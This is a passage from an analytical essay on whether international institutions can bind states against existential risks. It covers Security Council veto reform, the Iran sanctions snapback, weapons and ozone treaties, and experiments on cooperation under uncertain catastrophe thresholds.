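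The committee has little power to press states that are slow to comply. France told the Council at the 2004 vote that the committee would take all its decisions unanimously, according to the record hosted by Security Council Report, so any one of its fifteen members can block action. Resolution 1540 is therefore strong evidence that the Council can make a universal rule quickly when the great powers share an interest in it, but much weaker evidence that it can make states follow the rule.

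### The veto and how to amend the Charter

The veto comes from Article 27 of the Charter, which requires a substantive decision to include the "concurring votes of the permanent members". The Charter does not use the word "veto". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. A state that is party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but Chesterman notes that permanent members have voted anyway, and have even cast vetoes. The duty to abstain never applied to enforcement under Chapter VII.

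The founders of the UN chose this arrangement deliberately. The political scientist Inis Claude wrote in 1961 that they had made the Council incapable of enforcement "against, or against the will of, any of the Big Five". The international lawyer Bharat Desai cites the passage in Samvada World's *UN Security Council Reform*. The founders' choice is defensible, because the United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have joined an organisation that could order a war against them, and a Council that did order one might cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

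But the veto also blocks sanctions, investigations and even condemnation, and its holders use it to protect their friends as well as themselves. In 2022 the United States counted 26 Russian vetoes since 2009, 12 Chinese and four of its own. By September 2025, according to Chesterman, the United States had cast at least six over Gaza alone. These figures leave out resolutions that nobody proposed because a veto was certain.

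Changing the veto or the number of seats requires amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt the amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's 193 members (129 states), including all five permanent members, must then ratify it. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment. In effect, a little over a third of the US Senate can too, because US ratification requires a two-thirds Senate vote.

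The Council's only enlargement so far took effect on 31 August 1965 and raised its membership from eleven to fifteen. Decolonisation had roughly doubled the UN's membership since 1945, and the new states wanted seats. When the General Assembly voted in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union opposed the amendment, the United States and the United Kingdom abstained, and only the Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, voted in favour. All five ratified it within two years anyway. Permanent members can evidently give way to a large majority, but they gave up little here, since the four new seats were elected and carried no veto.

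Some reformers prefer Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can convene one, so the veto does not apply to that step. At a briefing summarised in IJR's *A Changing World* (2026), the South African scholar Tim Murithi argued for this route because it would give every state one vote. A conference could create political pressure and present a full draft to the world. But as Desai points out, anything it proposed would still need the consent of all five permanent members.

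### More seats, fewer vetoes, or no permanent members

The oldest type of proposal would add seats to the Council. The Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) wants more elected seats, as well as permanent seats for its own members and two African states, which would raise the number of permanent members from five to eleven. France supports all six new permanent seats in a Council of 25, according to UN Transcripts' *Reform of the Security Council* (2026), a machine transcript of the negotiating session of 15 June 2026.

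African governments have shared a position on Security Council reform, known as the Ezulwini Consensus, since 2005. In a statement on the African Union website, the African Group asks for at least two permanent seats with the veto and five non-permanent seats, with the African Union choosing who fills them. The Group would rather abolish the veto, but as long as it exists, the Group regards a permanent seat without one as an injustice.

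A rival group called Uniting for Consensus opposes any new permanent seats. Its twelve members include Italy, Pakistan, Mexico, South Korea and Canada, and several are regional rivals of the Group of Four (Germany, India, Brazil and Japan). In June, Italy argued on the group's behalf that only regular elections keep Council members accountable to other states. The principle is sound, but it would also deny the Group of Four permanent seats.

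All these plans would make the Council more representative. By Chesterman's figures, the group of Western European and similar states has about a seventh of the world's population but a third of the seats, while Africa and Latin America have no permanent member. Council decisions depend on states' compliance, and states may well comply more readily if they have a fair voice on the Council. But Chesterman doubts that greater legitimacy would make up for a loss of effectiveness, and complains that the argument over seats distracts from more feasible reforms.

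New vetoes would be the most obvious source of such a loss. If each veto holder independently objected to 10% of proposed measures, five holders would block 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of them. Adding two African states with vetoes would raise the share to 52%, and eleven holders would block 69%. Objections actually overlap, and a new member that always sided with an existing one would block nothing extra. But India, Brazil and the African states have often disagreed with all five present members, so some increase in blocked measures is likely.

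The Group of Four has tried to meet this concern. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Confronts Security Council Veto*, Brazil endorsed a version in which new permanent members would pledge not to use the veto for 15 years, pending a review. In the example above, that would keep the share of blocked measures at 41% while the pledge held. India still insists that new permanent members must have the veto, and its ambassador has dismissed permanent seats without one as "second class". Requiring two vetoes to block a measure would, on the same assumptions, lower the blocked share to about 8% with five veto holders and 30% with eleven, but it would need an amendment that all five current permanent members would have to accept.

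Other reformers try to limit the use of the veto rather than change who holds seats. France and Mexico lead an initiative that asks permanent members to voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. By June 2026, 118 states supported the initiative, but China, Russia and the United States supported neither it nor a similar code of conduct.

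General Assembly resolution 76/262, adopted in April 2022, is meant to discourage vetoes through embarrassment. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, and the state that cast the veto gets priority on the speakers' list. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that India's ambassador told a debate in October 2026 that the large number of vetoes since the resolution was adopted "tells a contrary story" to the hopes behind it. Nobody knows how many vetoes there would have been without the resolution, but they have clearly continued.

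The most radical option is to abolish the veto and replace permanent membership with election or regional rotation. In January 2026 the two diplomats who chair the reform negotiations offered an intermediate version, "fixed regional seats", in which each region would always have a seat but the state occupying it could change. The Group of Four rejected the idea, arguing that it left out the majority view in favour of expanding both the permanent and the elected seats, and that it was too early for proposals that did not come from member states. China has since spoken favourably of rotating regional seats but has not offered to give up its permanent seat.

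### Where the negotiations stand

UN members earlier discussed Council reform in the Open-Ended Working Group, which diplomats nicknamed the "Never-Ending Working Group". The present talks, the Intergovernmental Negotiations, began in 2009 under a mandate to find a solution with the "widest possible political acceptance". After 17 annual cycles, negotiators still have no draft text to negotiate over.

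Negotiations made some progress in the 2026 cycle. The African Union's heads of state adopted a detailed model for reform in February, and the co-chairs circulated it to all members on 7 April, according to the UN's *Reform of the Security Council*, the official record of the talks. On 10 June the co-chairs issued a revised paper on where states agreed and disagreed. Many delegations had wanted a "consolidated model" that would set out the competing options in one document.

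At the final session, on 15 and 16 June, states could not agree on how to describe their disagreement. Japan, for the Group of Four, counted more than 110 states in favour of expanding both the permanent and the elected seats. Italy replied that many states had not yet spoken, and that some of the 110 supported seats for individual countries while others supported regional seats. Even if the count is right, it is about 19 short of the 129 states needed for an amendment.

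On 28 July the Assembly rolled the talks over to its next session without a vote. India's ambassador compared the negotiations to a soul that passes through cycles of birth and death with "no liberation in sight". IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) blames the Uniting for Consensus group, which refuses to begin work on a text until there is consensus, although consensus is hard to reach without a text. This describes the deadlock fairly, but Uniting for Consensus is not the only group responsible. In June the African Group also made its participation in text-based talks conditional on prior agreement. Russia and Pakistan urged caution in July, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*.

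The reform process produced more statements in the autumn but no negotiating text. Khalilur Rahman, the new president of the General Assembly, intends to lead the process personally, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). On 22 October, China opposed a hasty consolidated model, text-based negotiations and "artificial timelines", according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). Because China has to ratify any amendment, enlarging the Council in the next few years looks unlikely.

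### The Iran snapback

The Council has found one way around the veto without amending the Charter. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The six wanted UN sanctions to return if Iran cheated, but Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto this.

Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing the default. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The Council would then have 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would return automatically. Russia therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could ensure their return by vetoing the resolution.

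France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the arrangement was due to expire.

Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states' notification had no legal effect because those states had skipped the deal's dispute settlement procedure and broken their own commitments under the deal. In October, Russia, China and Iran told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The Europeans and the United States treated the sanctions as legally binding again. Council members had disputed who could use the mechanism before. When the Trump administration tried to trigger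 it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, nearly all the other members refused to accept the attempt.

The snapback therefore worked as a voting rule, producing the legal outcome its designers intended despite the objections of two permanent members. It worked only partly as enforcement, because China buys most of Iran's exported oil and sanctions that China doesn't recognise are much less effective.

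The Council has used automatic measures elsewhere. In 1993 it approved sanctions on Haiti that would start on a set date unless the Secretary-General reported that they were unnecessary. A proposal by the Austrian diplomat Axel Marschik, which Chesterman discusses, would go further and attach fixed penalties to any finding that a state had grossly violated the Charter. The state might lose financial assistance, for example, or eligibility for election to UN bodies. Chesterman suspects that after the dispute over Iran, Council members will be reluctant to agree to such provisions again.

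### When the dangerous programme belongs to a permanent member

In the laboratory example, the offender was a small country. The most important case for existential risk is one in which the laboratory belongs to a permanent member such as China, Russia or the United States, because the permanent members are five of the nine nuclear-armed states, hold the great majority of the world's warheads, and include the two countries that lead in advanced AI.

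Under the present rules, the accused state would veto any measure. In the blocking example, its chance of objecting would be 100% instead of 10%, and the views of the other members would make no difference. The others could not remove it from the UN first, because suspension and expulsion both require a recommendation from the Council. The table applies the same case to each reform.

| Reform | Needs a Charter amendment? | Effect if a permanent member is the offender |
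|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | Yes | The offender keeps its veto, and up to six more states gain one |
| African common position | Yes | The offender keeps its veto, and at least two more states gain one |
| Uniting for Consensus | Yes | The offender keeps its veto |
| French-Mexican initiative | No | None, since a dangerous programme is not a mass atrocity |
| Resolution 76/262 | No | The Assembly debates the veto afterwards |
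| No permanent members | Yes | No veto, but the offender must have given it up beforehand |
| Snapback | No | No veto over the penalty, if the offender agreed to it in advance |

Adding permanent members with a veto would make this problem worse. India, for instance, has nuclear weapons, and a permanent seat with a veto would let it block Council action over its arsenal. Under the Group of Four's plan, the number of states that could block Council action against themselves would eventually rise from five to eleven.

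The French-Mexican initiative could in principle be extended to cover existential threats as well as atrocities. But governments usually deny that their own programmes threaten humanity, and because the pledge is voluntary, each would decide for itself whether it applied. This difficulty has existed since 1946, when American negotiators planned the control of atomic energy and Bernard Baruch demanded that no veto shield violators.

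When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution and recommend action by a two-thirds majority. It has done so over Ukraine and Gaza. Such a vote gives some political cover to states that already want to impose sanctions, but the Assembly can't oblige others to join them.

A snapback is the only mechanism in the table that could bind a permanent member without amending the Charter. The permanent members would adopt a resolution under which agreed penalties took effect after a finding of violation, unless the Council voted to stop them. Any of the other four permanent members could veto an offender's attempt to repeal the resolution later. But Russia and China accepted this arrangement in 2015 only for Iran, and a government would have to be quite worried about its rivals' programmes before it accepted the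 same risk for its own. The arrangement would also need someone trustworthy to make the finding, and it would have to last longer than the Iranian one, which expired after ten years.

Abolishing the veto would remove a legal obstacle to constraining the great powers, but the military obstacle would remain, because attacking a state with hundreds of nuclear warheads would be dangerous under any voting rule. Penalties would therefore have to stop short of war. The other members could restrict trade, finance or access to key materials, which might hurt even a large economy, though they would suffer too.

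### AI and other new threats

The Council has discussed dangers outside its traditional field and has sometimes acted on them. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. On Covid, it did not adopt a resolution calling for ceasefires until July 2020, more than three months after the WHO declared a pandemic. The delay was largely because the United States and China were quarrelling over whether to mention the WHO. In December 2021, twelve members voted for a draft resolution that would have treated climate change as a security risk, but Russia vetoed it.

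The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at the United Kingdom's initiative, and further meetings in December 2024 and September 2025, but none led to a binding decision. It has the legal power to adopt a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 that would require every state to license the most dangerous kinds of AI development and secure the resulting systems against theft. This would have to be a new resolution, because 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems. Since most of the leading AI developers are companies, such a rule could reach activity inside the United States and China, but only if both governments voted for it and applied it through their own laws.

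Scholars disagree on whether the Council should take on this work. In a book that Chesterman reviews, Larissa van den Herik argues that it should extend its remit to pandemics, climate change and cyber-security, because governments will otherwise look elsewhere. Her co-author Cai Congyan considers it a forum for power politics, in which the permanent members matter far more than the elected ones. Cai thinks inaction can be the lesser evil when the alternative is interference by great powers. The Council's record on Covid and climate change supports Cai's description more, but it does not show what the Council could do about a danger that all five permanent members feared for themselves, as they feared nuclear terrorism in 2004.

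Chesterman thinks the Council's greatest problem may be a mismatch between what people expect of it and what states are prepared to deliver, rather than its membership or procedures. He thinks modest changes, such as more open meetings and a larger role for the elected members, might slow its drift towards irrelevance if the five permanent members don't want it to become dysfunctional. He concedes that this is a big "if", but observes that all five have so far concluded that the alternatives are worse. The Soviet Union missed the vote authorising the defence of South Korea in 1950 because it was boycotting the Council, and it never boycotted the Council again.

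## What makes an international rule binding

Premise 2 holds that the world can both make rules that bind states and enforce them without a general government. China's purchases of Iranian oil despite the restored UN sanctions show that legal force alone is not enough to meet this premise.

People mean at least four different things when they call a rule binding. Legal obligation means that a state breaks international law if it disobeys. Verification means that other states can find out if it disobeys. Enforcement means that a state loses more than it gains by disobeying. Finally, a rule can be hard to leave, meaning that a state cannot easily escape it by giving notice. Few treaties have all four properties, but a speed limit does for most drivers. The law requires them to obey it, cameras detect speeding, fines punish it, and drivers cannot exempt themselves by giving notice.

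The economist Scott Barrett (2000) observes that no state has to join a treaty, and that a state that has joined may still be able to choose whether to comply. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* makes a similar point, drawn from the climate literature, that states need incentives to accept deep commitments, to stay in a treaty, and to do what they promised. A commitment is deep if it requires much more than a state would have done anyway.

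Depth matters because a high rate of compliance can mean that a treaty requires little of its members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, noted that nearly every country had joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and that compliance with it was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

### Four treaties compared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their evidence, so verification worked at least in part. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if a state "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and when it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it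 argued that only one day of the notice period remained. Other governments have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

The Security Council first imposed Chapter VII sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. It also ordered North Korea to give up its weapons, so leaving the treaty did not free the country from legal obligation for long, but by then it already had the bomb. Hood and Cormier (2026), in *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, count North Korea among the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

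The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention without leaving it. It was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet from the mid-1970s it ran a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site, and although the convention lets members complain to the Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. US compliance isn't strong evidence that the treaty worked either, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

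The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks in 2023. This is the best evidence that states can verifiably abolish a whole class of weapon, though most armies already considered poison gas of little use.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. A joint panel of the UN and the inspectorate found that the government used sarin again in 2017, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors had established who broke the rule, but nobody had imposed penalties severe enough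 to deter the violation. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* concludes from Syria's gas attacks that a treaty can have enforcement provisions "that are too weak to count".

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade in those chemicals with countries that stay outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and customers. Every UN member has joined. Compliance is monitored mainly through governments' own reports, but measurements of the atmosphere provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

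| Treaty | Verification | Enforcement | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Mainly through the Security Council | Three months' notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Three months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors, with a right to short-notice visits | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN | 90 days' notice |
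| Montreal Protocol | National reports; measurements of the atmosphere | Ban on trade with outsiders | One year's notice, then loss of trade |

All four treaties legally bind their members, so legal obligation can't explain why some worked better than others. One weakness of the three weapons treaties is that a member can lawfully leave in about three months. Leaving is harder politically than legally, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal from one of them. But even rare departures matter when safety depends on every capable state staying in. If nine states each had an independent 1% chance per year of leaving, the chance that all nine would still be members after 50 years would be 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%.

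The Montreal Protocol is legally almost as easy to leave as the others. Members stay because they would be worse off outside it, and because the trade ban would apply to them wherever they do business. The problem was also easier to solve because a handful of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and no government thought it needed CFCs to survive.

### When a state believes its survival is at stake

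A government might one day think it will be destroyed unless it breaks a rule against existential risk. Lawyers disagree about whether international law still binds a state in that position.

The most famous authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, requested by the General Assembly, on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. This finding did not create a right to use nuclear weapons as a last resort, and advisory opinions are not binding in any case.

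Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, explains the court's hesitation by comparing two kinds of emergency inside a country. If someone attacks a person in the street, the law permits self-defence within limits that a court can check afterwards. The victim may not kill fifty bystanders, even if that is the only way to survive. But if an invasion threatens the whole country, many legal systems let the government decide what is necessary, on the reasoning that the law cannot outlive the community.

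Dill finds that international law treats a threatened state only partly like the person in the street, even though international law would continue if that state disappeared. A state may use force only after an armed attack, and the laws of war forbid some methods, such as deliberately attacking civilians, however desperate the defender is. But in practice the defending state decides what it is fighting for, how much force is proportionate to that aim, and when to stop.

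Dill accepts two of these freedoms because they help states at war return to legal relations afterwards, but objects to letting a state judge for itself how much force is proportionate, since a war could then escalate until it endangered the international community. This objection is the part of the argument that matters most for existential risk. The case for relaxing the law is that law can't survive unless its community does, and by the same reasoning no state's survival could justify endangering everyone's.

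Dill also argues that international law would not need to give way like this if it were strongly enforced. People accept tight limits on self-defence under domestic law partly because they can call the police. A state that gives up a weapon has no such protection. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and other governments will remember this when asked to disarm.

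A government could also invoke necessity, a general excuse in the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out the accepted version in 2001. Breaking the rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the excuse if it helped to create the danger, or if the rule it broke excludes necessity as an excuse.

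The conditions for pleading necessity are strict. In 1997 Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice that environmental dangers had justified abandoning a dam project with Slovakia. The court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest but rejected the plea, because the dangers were uncertain or distant and Hungary had helped cause the situation. A state that made a forbidden pathogen to deter its enemies would almost certainly fail too, since the pathogen would endanger everyone else. Treaty drafters could remove any doubt by explicitly ruling out the plea.

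But the excuse matters little if a state can leave the treaty. The withdrawal clauses in the three weapons treaties let each government judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, so it need not convince a court. A court may also never get the chance to rule. Hood and Cormier conclude that the United States made an unlawful threat of force in 2016 when it flew a nuclear-capable bomber over South Korea in response to a North Korean test, because the test was neither an armed attack nor a sign that one was imminent. The United States faced no legal penalty.

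Law can still influence governments that nobody can punish. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, point out that wars of conquest, once common, became very rare after 1945, and that no UN member has disappeared through conquest. They acknowledge that nuclear deterrence and trade contributed. They also find that the ban on force has constrained small states much more than great powers, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed, and that three permanent members of the Security Council now seem willing to abandon it. So the UN Charter's most ambitious rule lasted for decades without reliable enforcement, but it was weakest against the states that matter most for existential risk.

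### Agreements that enforce themselves

If no authority above states can enforce an agreement, it has to work through its members' own interests. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from this lack of outside enforcement and calls an agreement self-enforcing if no country can gain by breaking or leaving it, given how the others would respond.

That response is hard to make credible. Suppose a hundred countries agree to cut pollution and one of them cheats. The others could threaten to start polluting again, but this would hurt them all to punish a single country, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheat. The cheat can foresee this. Barrett therefore requires punishments that the other countries would prefer to carry out. Under this condition, agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

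In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, but the limit can be below three or as high as 200 or more, depending on the problem. Having only nine nuclear-armed states therefore does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg later ran a laboratory game that shows how the nature of the problem can change. Ten players each start with some money and can buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten chips a player buys cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it. In some versions, each player also loses €15 in a "catastrophe" unless the group buys enough chips. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss, calculated from these rules, when each player buys either 15 chips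 or none.

| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | All ten buy 15 | The other nine buy 15, you buy none | You buy 15, the others none | Nobody buys any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe possible | +€1.50 | +€6.75 | −€5.25 | €0 |
| Exactly 150 | +€1.50 | −€8.25 | −€20.25 | −€15 |
| Unknown, between 100 and 200 | −€6.00 | −€3.00 | −€20.25 | −€15 |

With no catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of the collective action problem. A player who does not pay gets €6.75 instead of €1.50 if the others pay, and €0 instead of −€5.25 if they do not.

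A known threshold of 150 chips reverses this. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, they have 135, and the tenth player's 15 chips decide whether the catastrophe happens. That player ends up with a gain of €1.50 if they buy the chips and a loss of €8.25 if they refuse. The threat of that loss is enough reason to contribute, so the other players don't need to punish anyone who refuses. The game becomes a coordination problem, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others do.

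Trust still matters, because buying 15 chips alone is the worst outcome in the table. The chips cost a player €5.25 after their small return and save €15 only if all nine others do their part. They are therefore worth buying if the chance of that is at least 5.25/15, or 35%. If each of the others is independently 90% reliable, the chance is 0.9⁹, or 39%, just enough. At 85% reliability it falls to 23%, and a sensible player doesn't buy them. Verification can therefore be valuable even if nobody wants to cheat, because it lets each state see that the others are doing their share.

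The dilemma returns when nobody knows where the threshold lies. If the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200 with equal probability, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. Contributing an expensive chip costs the player €0.95 after its return, so the player doesn't contribute it.

A treaty can also use trade to change players' incentives. According to the table, a player with no catastrophe to fear gains €5.25 by holding back while the others contribute. If the other nine stopped trading with a player who held back, and this cost the player more than €5.25, contributing would be the better choice. The Montreal Protocol works this way, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes Barrett's view that climate negotiators should learn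 from it. In slides for a talk, Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so negotiators should use it for coordination.

Even trade sanctions work only if enough states take part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a public good turns the problem, at best, into a coordination game. A trade ban imposed by only two small countries mostly hurts those two, but once nearly every country joins, hardly any can bear the loss of trade from staying out. The same ban puts less pressure on an economy so large that its trading partners need it as much as it needs them.

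But a great power can be disciplined in this way. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the next presidential election. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett uses the case to show that a credible threat may never have to be carried out. The arrangement proved fragile, however. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which left it unable to hear new appeals from December 2019. Steel tariffs also matter much less to a government than a weapon it thinks it needs.

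Outside pressure may also discourage voluntary cooperation. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan point to studies of private contracts in which the threat of sanctions seemed to make people less willing to cooperate without them. They think too much coercion could do the same between states. This is a reason to be cautious about coercing states that would have kept their word anyway, but a weaker reason when a single violation could cause a disaster.

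### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. They did not tell the students the game was about climate change. Each player first made a nonbinding proposal for the group's target and a nonbinding pledge of a personal contribution, then decided how many chips to buy. The game had four versions, each played by ten groups, which combined a threshold of either exactly 150 chips or anywhere from 100 to 200 with a loss of either exactly €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values afterwards.

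Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe: all ten that were unsure how bad it would be, and eight of the ten that knew. None of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold avoided catastrophe. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced at least an 80% risk of it.

When both the threshold and the loss were known, groups bought 151 chips on average, and 98% of students bought at least as many as they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but they bought about half as many chips, and 82% broke their pledges. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, each because a single student broke a pledge.

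In the model, cooperation can hold only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips, which is the loss from catastrophe (€15) divided by the net cost of an expensive chip (€0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this limit in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students, again in groups of ten, and five ranges that all centred on 150.

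| Range of possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three wider versions, only one group had any chance, at 7%. Cooperation therefore collapsed between widths of 10 and 20 chips, where the theory had predicted.

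In these experiments people played for real only once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people at an Australian university played ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240, and some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Nine of ten groups contributed at least $120 when they knew the threshold, and three of ten when they did not. After a warning that put the threshold between $108 and $132, seven of ten did. The difference between three and seven groups was not statistically significant, although the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. After a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, only four groups reached $120. Early warning may therefore help, but only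 if it is precise and arrives while there is still time to act.

These results seem discouraging for existential risks, whose thresholds are rarely known. Nobody knows how many warheads would cause a nuclear winter, or how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it. However, according to the formula, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger, though the experiments could not test this. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory hold even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Human extinction would be a far larger loss, so governments that took it seriously should be able to cooperate despite great uncertainty.

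Governments may not take the threat of catastrophe seriously. In the version of the experiment with a threshold of 150, a player who thought there was less than a 35% chance that the catastrophe was real would do better to hold back, even if all the others contributed. Leaders who care mainly about the next few years, or who think the danger is imaginary, will behave as if the loss were small. The students also all faced the same costs, which states would not. So although the experiments are good evidence about how incentives work, they are much weaker evidence about what particular governments would do.

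### The record of real treaties

In 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the largest review so far of whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what they were meant to do. The review found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security.

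Some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, while reducing child labour was one of the largest benefits of the main postwar trade agreement. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for breaking them.

Outside trade and finance, the review compared four treaty features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This supports Barrett's theory, but it does not prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work, because states may agree to strong penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

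The timing of treaties' effects raises another doubt about how much legal obligation matters. Hoffman's article *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) reports that effects were much smaller at ratification than at signing and disappeared when the treaty came into force. Hoffman argues that treaties work mostly by changing what governments regard as normal while they negotiate. Another possible explanation is that governments make the required changes before a treaty becomes law, so the legal duty has little further effect.

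The review found no significant effect for security treaties, as Hoffman confirms in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, but there are reasons not to apply this directly to arms control. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the agreements that limited the American and Soviet arsenals. It also converted very different outcomes to a common statistic that measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large or valuable it is. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had stopped just three countries from building nuclear weapons over half a century, the effect might not show up in the data but could still be one of the most useful any treaty has had.

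That treaty's effect is also hard to measure because countries are not assigned to it at random. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that governments choose whether to join, and that many of those that joined gladly had never wanted nuclear weapons. A low rate of proliferation among members could therefore reflect who joined. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* considers this objection and the complaint that a treaty without its own enforcement is a "scrap of paper", but still concludes that, on balance, the evidence suggests the treaty has limited proliferation to some extent. That seems right, although the size of the effect is unknown. After the latest review conference failed, Meyer (2026) argued in *Requiem for a Treaty* that the treaty was losing credibility.

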